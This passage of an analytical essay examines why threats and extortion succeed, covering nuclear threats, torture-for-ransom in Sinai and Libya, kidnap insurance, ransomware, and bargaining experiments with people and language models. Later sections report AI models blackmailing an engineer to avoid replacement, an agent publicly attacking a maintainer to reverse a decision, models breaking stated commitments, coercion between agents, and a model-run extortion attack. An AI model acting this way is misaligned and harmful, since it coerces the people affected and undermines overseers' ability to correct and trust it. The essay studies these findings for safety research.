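The record of nuclear threats can miss governments that back down before anyone threatens them. Suppose ten governments consider defying a nuclear power, and seven drop the idea because they fear its weapons. The nuclear power threatens the other three, which all refuse. The record would then contain three failures and no successes, although nuclear weapons had changed the behaviour of seven governments. Downes and Glaser argue that a milder form of this selection occurs whenever a crisis escalates in stages. The less determined side tends to drop out early,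 so by the time somebody makes a nuclear threat, the two sides are often well matched and the size of their arsenals is a poor guide to who will win. A nuclear advantage should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945.

Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for selection effects in several ways. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states, which is evidence against the explanation that nuclear states had a low success rate because they made threats only over the most important issues. A statistical model that estimated both the chance of a threat being made and its chance of success gave similar results. These tests can correct only for factors the researchers could measure, which do not include a leader's private estimate of an opponent's resolve.

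Downes and Glaser doubt that many important concessions have gone unnoticed. They argue that a target that foresees a nuclear threat can usually wait and concede only if the threat comes, and they know of no case in which a state made a large concession in advance. This argument is weaker for small concessions, which a government could make without anyone noticing. It is also weaker when the threatener can commit itself irrevocably before making the threat, because by then it may be too late for the target to bargain.

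## Kidnapping, torture for ransom and ransomware

Criminals often carry out their threats, so there is much more evidence about criminal extortion than about nuclear threats. Some of these criminals cause suffering purely as leverage, using nothing more advanced than a mobile phone.

### Torture by telephone in Sinai and Libya

From 2009, gangs in Egypt's Sinai desert bought or abducted migrants, most of them Eritrean, and tortured them for ransom. *Sinai Trafficking* (Van Reisen and Rijken, 2015) draws on more than 200 recorded interviews with survivors and with hostages still in captivity. The captors made hostages telephone relatives or friends, and often tortured them during the call to make the listener pay.

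In another report, the two researchers and the journalist Meron Estefanos estimated that there were around 25,000 victims over four years and that ransoms totalled around €450 million, according to ECRE's *New report brings to light the horror of human trafficking in Sinai*. That is about €18,000 per victim, including those whose families never paid. These are rough figures for a lawless region. The interviewees were not a random sample, since most contacts began when victims or their families approached the researchers.

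An earlier study, *Human Trafficking in the Sinai* by van Reisen, Estefanos and Rijken, found ransom demands of up to $50,000. Van Reisen writes that the money came from relatives in the hostages' home countries and in the diaspora. Girmay Berhane, a 23-year-old Eritrean, told The Washington Times (2013) that his captors wanted $50,000 from each person in his group. When the hostages said this was too much, the captors beat them with sticks, metal pipes and chains.

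Gangs in Libya still use the same method. *Business as Usual* (2026), a report by the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) and the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with more than 95 migrants, asylum seekers and refugees. It describes traffickers, armed groups and officials who torture detainees until they pay for their release. A Kenyan man whose family paid $10,000 said his captors beat the hostages every day, phoned their families from different numbers and killed a boy who rebelled. Arab News' *Detained migrants in Libya endure torture, sexual violence, extortion under profit-driven model* quotes him saying the captors promised to continue "until our people paid the ransom."

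Relatives who hear the torture know that the captors are willing to hurt the hostage. Each beating is evidence that another will follow, and the captors can always threaten something worse. Killing the hostage would end their chance of a ransom, but they lose almost nothing by continuing to beat him after a refusal. In Baliga and Ely's model, torture becomes less effective because the interrogator dislikes it and comes to believe that a silent suspect knows nothing. Neither consideration gave the Sinai gangs much reason to stop. They showed no reluctance, and a family that said it had no money might still be able to borrow some or collect it from Eritreans abroad.

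Baumann suggested that a threatener might prove its commitment by carrying out part of the threat. Hostages in Sinai and Libya suffer from the first telephone call onward, even if their families pay as fast as they can. Most of the suffering may therefore come from demonstrating the threat rather than from failed bargaining.

The captors' promises were much less reliable than their threats. Van Reisen, Estefanos and Rijken report that many hostages died, often after their families had paid. Gangs also sold hostages to one another, so a family that paid one gang might then face a demand from another. Families kept paying anyway. Many parents would give everything they had to reduce their child's risk of death from, say, 80 percent to 40 percent.

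Some threats worked even though nobody is known to have carried them out. Captors told hostages that they would sell their organs, and several news organisations reported such sales. Van Reisen and Rijken confirmed that captors made this threat but found no evidence of a sale.

The gangs had ordinary resources, but they needed a place to operate. Van Reisen and Rijken cite reports that Sudanese and Egyptian police and soldiers handed migrants to traffickers, and that Eritrean officers took part in the trade. The first ransoms were fairly low. Because families paid, organised criminals saw a business worth investing in, and the demands rose.

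### Selten's model of kidnapping

A kidnapper who doesn't enjoy violence has the same problem as Alice with her button. Once the family has refused to pay, killing the hostage brings no money and may lengthen the kidnapper's prison sentence. Selten (1976) analysed this problem in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, using his own test of subgame perfection.

In the model, the kidnapper demands a ransom D and the family offers an amount C. A calm kidnapper would take whatever the family offered and release the hostage, so if every kidnapper were calm, the family would offer nothing. Selten therefore assumed that a kidnapper who gets less than he asked for may lose his temper and kill the hostage, with probability a × (1 − C/D). The parameter a is the chance of a killing if the family offers nothing, and the chance falls to zero if it offers the full amount. The police then catch the kidnapper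 with probability q. If they catch him after he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

Let w be the family's loss if the hostage dies, measured in money. The most profitable demand is then

D = a/(1 + a) × w/(1 − q)

and the family meets it in full. If the kidnapper asked for more, the family would offer less and accept some risk of a killing.

If w is $1 million, the police catch one kidnapper in five, and a is 0.25, the kidnapper's best demand is $250,000. If a is only 0.01, his best demand is still about $12,400. Even a small chance that he will lose his temper and act against his own interest is enough for him to extract money without a commitment device.

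In the model, better policing raises the ransom the kidnapper demands, because the family expects to recover it more often, but lowers his profit. Kidnapping stops being worthwhile once q times his loss from being caught exceeds a/(1 + a) × w. In the first example, that happens when his loss from being caught exceeds $1 million.

No hostage dies in Selten's solution, because both sides know all the numbers and the kidnapper chooses a demand that the family will meet. In real kidnappings, the kidnapper has to guess what the family can afford, and the family has to guess how dangerous the kidnapper is.

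### The ransom market

Insurers have made some of this guesswork unnecessary, as the political economist Anja Shortland describes in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom*. They mainly try to control the size of ransoms, because unusually high profits attract more kidnappers and would eventually ruin the insurance market. But each insurer is tempted to settle its own cases quickly by paying too much, which raises costs for the others.

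The solution was a club of about 20 firms that sell or reinsure all kidnapping insurance at Lloyd's of London and follow common rules when they resolve a case. Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks the rules, and outsiders lack the information to compete because victims rarely say what they paid. Shortland's summary in Good Authority, *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, reports that most kidnappings can be settled for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

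The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance* gives a survival rate of roughly 97.5 percent for cases in which professional insurers and negotiators are involved. This rate doesn't apply to kidnapping in general, because people with insurance tend to work for companies and charities that also pay for protection and advice, and the figure leaves out hostages like those in Sinai.

Kidnappers in this market can easily convince people that they might kill, since they hold the hostage and some kidnappers do kill. Their promise to release the hostage is also believable, because guarding a hostage costs money and risks discovery, so a kidnapper who has his ransom has little to gain by keeping the hostage. A kidnapper who plans to kidnap again also needs the next family to expect a release. Negotiators who see many cases can tell families which groups keep their bargains, so the insurers'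 club helps reliable kidnappers as well as their victims.

### Do no-concessions policies work?

The United States has the best-known policy of refusing to pay terrorist kidnappers. The policy began in March 1973, when gunmen in Khartoum were holding several diplomats and a reporter asked President Nixon about their demands. Nixon replied that the government would not give in to blackmail. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) recounts that the gunmen heard this on the radio and carried out their threat hours later, killing two Americans and a Belgian.

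The policy rests on the idea that paying encourages more kidnapping. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this idea by sorting countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They then used a statistical model to estimate the rate of kidnappings and identify when it changed. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 percent.

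Other researchers have found little or no such effect. A RAND study in the 1970s found almost no correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later political kidnappings. It noted that terrorists gained publicity and caused alarm even when governments refused their demands. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* reviewed 45 years of cases and found little evidence that the policy deters kidnappings, though it cited one study that found otherwise.

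Among Western hostages taken since 2001, the think tank New America counted 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. Its report *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* attributes these numbers to kidnappers mostly taking whoever is available in unstable countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The counts alone can't establish whether this is right, because they don't show how many Americans or Italians were living in dangerous places.

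These findings can both be true. Suppose that an Italian ransom pays for a gang's next ten kidnappings, and the gang seizes any foreigner it can find. The payment has caused more kidnapping, but Italians are no more likely than others to be the victims. Brandt and colleagues measured whether concessions lead to more kidnapping, while New America measured whether kidnappers target citizens of countries that pay. The size of the effect that Brandt and colleagues found is uncertain, because governments did not make concessions at random. A group strong enough to win a negotiation may also be strong enough to kidnap more people.

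Two declines in hostage-taking that looked like successes for the refusal to negotiate coincided with other changes. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas* attributes the decline of kidnapping in Latin America to the destruction of the groups involved, often through brutal repression. Embassy takeovers declined as governments fortified their embassies.

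It is much clearer that refusing to pay harms the hostages. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from European Union countries, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. If refusal does reduce kidnapping, it partly benefits travellers from other countries, while the harm falls on the refusing country's own hostages. The insurers at Lloyd's face a similar conflict between what is best in one case and what is best for the whole market, but they chose to keep payments small instead of refusing them.

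### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can sell the victim the key. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it, and some now skip the encryption. Security companies publish new figures every few months, so the best current data on extortion comes from ransomware.

Estimates of how many victims pay vary widely because they count different victims. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports an estimate for 2025 by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, publishes payment rates for its own cases, including those in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (Coveware, 2026). One of its specialists gave the overall rate in an interview with ASCII.jp, *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). Sophos' *State of Ransomware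 2026* (2026) and SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) give survey results. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) counts publicly known decisions about whether to pay.

| Victims counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis's estimate | 2025 | 28% |
| Coveware's cases | April to June 2026 | 19% |
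| Coveware's cases of data theft only | April to June 2026 | 15% |
| Organisations with encrypted data in the Sophos survey | 2026 report | 48% |
| Extorted organisations in a Proofpoint survey | 2026 report | 54% |
| Victims whose decision became public | January to August 2026 | just under 9% |

The last figure is probably far too low for victims as a whole, because a company that pays has good reason not to disclose it. The Sophos figure leaves out victims who stopped the encryption, and they had less need to pay. Coveware's clients have professional advice, which may make them more willing to refuse.

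Refusals have reduced the gangs' income only slightly. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis traced $820 million in payments in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, and expects that later discoveries could push the 2025 total above $900 million. The median payment rose 368 percent to nearly $60,000. Payments in Coveware's cases are larger. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives a median of $400,000 and an average of just over $1 million for the third quarter of 2026.

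Gangs can tolerate so many refusals because their threats cost little to make and even less to carry out. In 2021 the gang CL0P used a single software flaw to steal data from more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of them paid, probably earning the gang tens of millions of dollars. The method of attack reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Publishing a victim's files takes some storage space and a website. If publishing costs $1,000 per victim and a payment would bring $400,000, carrying out the threat is worthwhile even if only one victim in 400 pays.

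Extortionists therefore routinely carry out their threats. In July 2026 a gang called Everest demanded $12.3 million from the Swiss train manufacturer Stadler Rail, and published 201 gigabytes of the company's data when it refused. Berlin's state government refused a demand for $2.3 million from another gang, Rhysida, which then published 5.7 terabytes of files, including citizens' personal information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* describes both cases. Much of the harm in the Berlin case fell on people who had no say in the government's decision.

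Victims refuse larger demands more often. In the publicly known cases reported by DCOD, the median demand that victims refused was $700,000, compared with $250,000 in the cases they settled. The gang Akira, which targets medium-sized companies and locks all their machines, collected from nearly 19 percent of its victims, about twice the overall rate. These figures fit the theory that a smaller demand lowers the critical risk, though large demands also tend to go to large organisations, which recover more easily without paying.

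### When the criminals keep their word

A ransomware gang that sells decryption keys has a strong reason to deliver them, because victims would stop paying if the keys never worked. Each victim can also see whether the files open. A promise to delete stolen data is harder to trust, because the gang can keep a copy without anyone outside it knowing.

For years, many advisers told victims that the gang LockBit would delete their data after payment, because its business depended on keeping its promises. In February 2024, police forces took over LockBit's systems and found data that victims had paid it to delete. The gang's record had looked good until then because victims couldn't see that it had broken its promises. Coveware concludes that it took a very long time to discover that the usual advice was wrong.

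Other victims learned sooner that paying had not ended the threat. In 2026, the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data, and the gang later began extorting MIP's clients. Klue, a software company, reportedly paid one gang and then learned that another had samples of the same data. One victim paid eight times, according to the Coveware specialist who spoke to ASCII.jp. In the Proofpoint survey, 22 percent of the British organisations that paid faced another demand.

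Distrust seems to have made theft a weaker threat. Coveware says mass data-theft campaigns like CL0P's are becoming less effective, and thinks some gangs may go back to simpler tactics with more predictable results. Encryption would be an obvious choice, because the victim can check that a key works. Fewer victims may also pay in theft-only cases because the theft doesn't stop a company from operating, and payment rarely frees the company from its legal duty to report it.

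Reputation also works badly when the extortionists keep changing. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 groups claimed victims on their websites, 42 of them for the first time. A new gang has no record for victims to check, and a gang that plans to disappear soon has little reason to build a good record.

### AI tools in extortion

AI has mostly changed the early stages of ransomware attacks. Criminals use it to write more convincing fraudulent emails and to research their targets, according to Proofpoint findings reported by SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that AI may help explain why gangs claimed 61 percent more attacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

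In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, its name for an extortion attack that a language model had carried out. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* explains that a person set up the equipment, supplied the first login details and chose the victim. The model then broke into a database server, corrected a failed login in 31 seconds, encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and wrote a ransom note.

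The attack was quick, and the program automated both the harm and the ransom demand, but it could not have restored the data in return for payment. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, it displayed the decryption key once and never saved it. It apparently had no way to collect the money either, because the Bitcoin address in the note was a well-known example from software documentation, which the model had probably memorised.

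AI makes it cheaper to attack many victims, and a gang that spends less on each attack can tolerate more refusals. It may then carry out more of its threats, even if each victim is as sceptical as before. None of this involves a new way to make threats credible.

### Larger stakes

Of the tactics in these cases, inflicting harm in instalments carries over most directly to threats with larger stakes. Families could hear what the captors in Sinai were doing, so the captors didn't need a reputation with a particular family or a device that bound them to continue. Someone able to create suffering in artificial minds could likewise show a target a small sample of it. The captors also had no quarrel with the relatives and sought them out because they cared about the hostage, much as a threatener without compassion might pick out a compassionate opponent.

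A sample of the threatened harm proves that the threatener is able and willing to cause some of it. It is weaker evidence that the threatener would spend a large share of its resources on causing more after a refusal. Kidnappers and ransomware gangs need almost no resources to beat a hostage or leak data. Their behaviour would therefore be a poor guide to whether threats of astronomical suffering would be carried out if creating that suffering took a lot of resources. If whoever controlled enough computers became able to create it with a small share of their resources, such threats might be carried out as often as they are in ransomware.

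Criminals also rely on repetition, which lets them learn what people will pay, spread their costs over many victims and sometimes maintain a reputation for releasing hostages or handing over decryption keys. A one-off threat of astronomical suffering would have none of these advantages. The threatener's promise to stop would also be hard to verify, like a promise to delete stolen data, because it would be hard to check that no copies of the suffering minds were still running.

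Most ransoms are small compared with what the victim stands to lose, which keeps the critical risk low. A threatener that wanted control over much of the future would be asking for far more, so it would have to make its threat more believable or more severe.

These crimes flourish where the police are weak, complicit or in another country. Insurers and governments can limit them because both are stronger than any single gang. A party powerful enough to threaten suffering on an astronomical scale might face no stronger party that could restrain it.

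## Experiments with people and with language models

Criminals and governments choose which threats to make, and outsiders seldom learn what each side believed at the time. In an experiment, researchers can control what a threat costs, ask participants what they expect, and count how often they carry out their threats. However, the stakes in these experiments are always small or imaginary.

### Rejecting unfair offers

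In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, rejecting costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. If the two are strangers who will never meet again, the responder can't gain a better offer or a reputation for toughness by rejecting. Alice is in the same position once Bob has refused to pay, because pressing the button can only lose her money.

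Many people reject low offers anyway. Across 75 experimental results from 37 papers, proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and responders turned down 16 percent of offers. Rejection rates vary between experiments. In a well-known $10 game from 1991, cited in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016), proposers offered 39 percent on average and responders rejected 27 percent of offers. Responders are very likely to reject offers of 20 percent or less.

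The unspoken threat of rejection gives even selfish proposers a reason to be generous. If responders rejected half of all $2 offers, a proposer dividing $10 would earn an average of $4 by offering $2. Offering $4 would earn nearly $6 on average if responders almost always accepted.

*Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), a meta-analysis, reports that the amount of money at stake has almost no effect on the share that proposers offer. But responders reject offers less often as the sum grows, since turning down 20 percent of $1,000 costs them $200. Similarly, Dufwenberg and colleagues found that far fewer people punished when it cost them $5 than when it cost $1. Responders' behavior also varies by region, while proposers behave much the same everywhere. Researchers have mostly failed to explain the regional differences with cultural traits.

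These results show that ordinary people will carry out a threat at a loss to themselves with nothing further to gain, and that they do so less often as the loss grows. The results can't show how many people would do so if the loss were enormous. If none of 300 participants carried out a ruinous threat, up to about 1 percent of the population might still be willing to. A target whose critical risk was one in 1,000 would then have reason to give in, and no laboratory study of the usual size could rule out a risk above that level.

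The ultimatum game is also closer to retaliation than to extortion. A responder who rejects $2 is usually reacting to what looks like unfair treatment, and may be motivated by anger, whereas an extortionist is the one making the unfair demand. The target of extortion may have more in common with the responder, because refusing means accepting a loss to deny someone an undeserved gain. If targets behave like responders, some will refuse even when giving in would leave them better off.

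### Binding oneself to a demand

People rarely have a perfect commitment device, but an experimenter can give them one. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena play 16 rounds of bargaining over €12, each with a new opponent. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. One group played an ordinary ultimatum game. In the second, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum share, which the computer showed to the proposer and enforced. In the third, both players could bind themselves simultaneously.

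When only the responder can commit, they should demand €10, since a selfish proposer would settle for the remaining €2. No responder did so, and their commitments averaged about €6, an even split. Some asked for more than half, and did so more often when the proposer could not commit. Proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game were greedier, and seven of them tried at least once to keep €10 or more. The ability to commit still helped the responders, who earned €1.24 more per round on average than those in the ordinary game.

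When both players could commit, nearly everyone committed to €5 or €6 by the later rounds and almost every pair agreed, although incompatible demands could have destroyed most of the money. The chance of agreement in the final round was about 26 percentage points higher than in the ordinary ultimatum game. It had risen by roughly two points per round, so failures must have been common at first. These players had 15 rounds to practice, and parties to a commitment race over the future might not.

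Chlaß and Miettinen explain the restraint partly by reciprocity, since a responder who leaves the other player a fair share can expect less resentment. Students dividing a windfall also have an obvious fair solution, which two parties with different ideas of fairness may lack. No one in the experiment could threaten anything worse than a failed deal. The results are evidence against the view that people given a perfect commitment device will generally use it to take all they can. They provide little evidence about the unusual person who would seek out such a device to extort others.

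People also pass up chances to make their commitments credible. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders announced the lowest offer they would take and chose a penalty for accepting less. Fewer than 40 percent chose a penalty large enough to make the announcement fully credible, although proposers offered more to those who did. In a further treatment, responders learned the lowest share that the proposer would accept. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this did not change how responders committed, so the danger of a clash did not seem to restrain them.

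Players can also commit by refusing to look at the other side's demand. A target of extortion can do this by refusing to read the threatener's proof. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen 2007), players could choose not to see their opponent's demand, but they learned to use this option only after substantial time. Delegation seems to come more easily. In a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, proposers and responders both benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives were visible.

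Two other studies suggest that the power to commit matters less in practice than in theory. Bolton and Karagözoğlu had 86 pairs of students act as department heads dividing a salary budget. Two natural outcomes were an even split and the 75–25 split the company had used in earlier years. Giving the better performer the right to make an irrevocable final offer helped that player, but most settlements stayed between these two splits. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit*, tested a model that predicts fewer agreements when one side can commit and each side's costs are private. The predicted effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for motives other than money.

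### Language models in bargaining games

Researchers have run many of the same games with language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares four families of models with human players. As responders in the ultimatum game, GPT, Llama and Qwen models accepted lower offers than people did, but DeepSeek models did not. This suggests that most of the models were less likely than people to refuse an offer when refusing was costly.

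A change of prompt or internal state can alter that. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards sadness or disgust, and most of the models then rejected more offers, as people in those moods do. The researchers caution that the models may have learned the human results from their training data, because the ultimatum game is so widely studied. A model also has no use for the dollars in such a game, so the experiments don't measure what it would sacrifice. They may still help to predict what it would do with control of real money.

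A model's threats are worth little if it doesn't do what it says it will. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measures how often models broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of several games, each played among copies of one model. The averages differ enormously from game to game:

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: order cheap or expensive food when sharing the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
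| El Farol: go to a bar that may be overcrowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons: use a shared resource | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma: do a costly task that benefits everyone | 29% | 62% | 66% |

GPT also broke fewer commitments with experience. In a game about contributing to a common fund, it broke 97 percent of them in the first round and 5 percent in the last. A target that had seen one of these models keep its commitments in one setting would have had little basis for judging its threats in another.

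In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), researchers assigned public promises to the models, then had each model act in private. The models readily broke the promises when they stood to gain. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than if the models had chosen the promises themselves, though the researchers expect that models would break those too.

Visible programs avoid this problem, because the program itself makes the move. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code, and let the models revise them over repeated games. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. Readable code therefore didn't prevent deception, though an opponent able to analyse the code could discover it.

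Models can also help with that analysis. Duclaux and colleagues needed to prove how each pair of eight simple programs would play against each other. They wrote some proofs by hand and obtained others from an agent built on Claude models, with software checking every step. This is a working example of machines verifying conditional commitments, but the programs were tiny and written to be analysed. The games also don't show whether models would settle on extortionate equilibria.

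### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

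Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a longer simulation, known as Project Kahn after Herman Kahn. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made an action more extreme than the one a model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

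At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
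| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Opponents' ratings of its recent announcements as "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident pushed a lesser attack to the top of the scale. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Their opponents' ratings roughly match this difference. Claude was most reliable when little was at stake, and 84 percent of its low-level actions matched what it had announced. Of its most extreme actions, 60 percent went beyond what it had announced and none fell short. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But these figures group turns by the action Claude took, so they don't measure how often it carried out its gravest threats. If it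 threatened a nuclear strike and then held back, that turn would count as a low-level action.

Nuclear threats and attacks usually did not make an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that involved tactical weapons or worse. In one game, Gemini threatened a full nuclear launch against GPT-5.2's cities unless GPT-5.2 stopped all operations, but Gemini lost without launching.

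A player's reputation for bluffing could endanger its opponent. In another game, GPT-5.2 had announced a large escalation and then done much less. Gemini noted this habit and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Believing the other side did not guarantee safety either. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh.

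No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action on a turn gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A model that conceded would lose territory and get no credit for the lives it saved, whereas real leaders who gave way, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, had cities to protect.

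GPT-5.2 was also far more willing to use nuclear weapons in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won six of these eight games and lost all four games without a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, though, so the deadlines may not account for the whole change.

The simulation is also a weak test of threats because players saw an announcement only after both sides had acted, so they could not give in to a new threat before the other side acted on it. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for precise rates. The simulation does show that models can reason about credibility, bluff, and exploit what an opponent believes about them without any special commitment technology, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with real weapons. Real nuclear powers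 have been far more restrained, but no humans played Payne's games, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

People may find a threat more believable when a machine would carry it out. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that automated nuclear threats can gain credibility because they reduce human control.

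### Models that blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

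Anthropic designed the scenario to make the models choose between failure and harm, and said that real situations usually offer better alternatives. The rates therefore don't predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. They also measure only threats, not how often a model would have exposed the affair after a refusal or whether a real engineer would have given in.

The threat needed no advanced commitment ability, because sending one email would have had almost no downside for the model. The assurance was weaker because the model would still have had the information about the affair after the engineer complied, just as a ransomware gang can keep a copy of stolen data.

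The models may have been acting out a familiar story instead of pursuing a goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way its original training data had taught it to expect an AI to act. Its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no practice using software tools. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. However, *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning. Models also blackmailed when the replacement had the same goals as they did, so protecting their goals can't be the whole explanation.

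Anthropic has since greatly reduced this behaviour in its own models. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the test without blackmailing anyone. Kutasov and colleagues report that training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

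A perfect score can mislead if the training resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. An AI agent has already tried to coerce someone outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a volunteer maintaining the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

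### Threats between models

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) studies models that try to get another model to approve something it is assessing. When the attacking model used coercion, it punished the target as a demonstration in 65 percent of transcripts and made a conditional threat in 54 percent. Two Claude models put threats in their messages less than 1 percent of the time. But in about 70 percent of transcripts from one of the three experiments, they used a tool that penalised the target, nearly always by recording its review as an obstacle to releasing the product. Checking only for threatening language would have missed these penalties.

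Of the targets that refused despite a threat, 80 percent named the coercion and 77 percent wrote that it had no bearing on their assessment. Targets that approved never gave the threat as a reason. The models' explanations may be incomplete, so this doesn't prove that the threats had no influence. Refusing also had minor consequences for these models compared with what a family stands to lose when it refuses a kidnapper. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests more directly how models respond to different kinds of threats.

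## Which parts of a suffering-risk scenario need transformative AI

Kidnappers, governments and language models already make threats, but none of them could cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk. A threatener would need the power to create that much suffering and keep it going, and would need to be safe from anyone who might punish it. The target would have to care about the victims, have something worth demanding, and believe that the threatener has this power and would use it.

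Much research on catastrophic AI risk concerns powerful systems with goals of their own. Clifton is also concerned about people with narrow but powerful AI tools. Clifton expects machine intelligence to change how well parties can commit themselves, build successors and model one another, and thinks the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. The table gives a rough judgement of how each ingredient would fare in three settings.

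| Ingredient | States with today's weapons | People using powerful but narrow AI | Autonomous transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to create the suffering | No | Only if they can run vast numbers of minds that suffer | Plausible, if artificial minds can suffer |
| Proof of that power | Easy for bombs | Hard for secret or untested technology | Hard, because outsiders struggle to measure AI capabilities |
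| Belief that it would be used | Possible through fanaticism, anger or shared risk | The same, plus automated systems | The same, perhaps plus readable or self-modified code |
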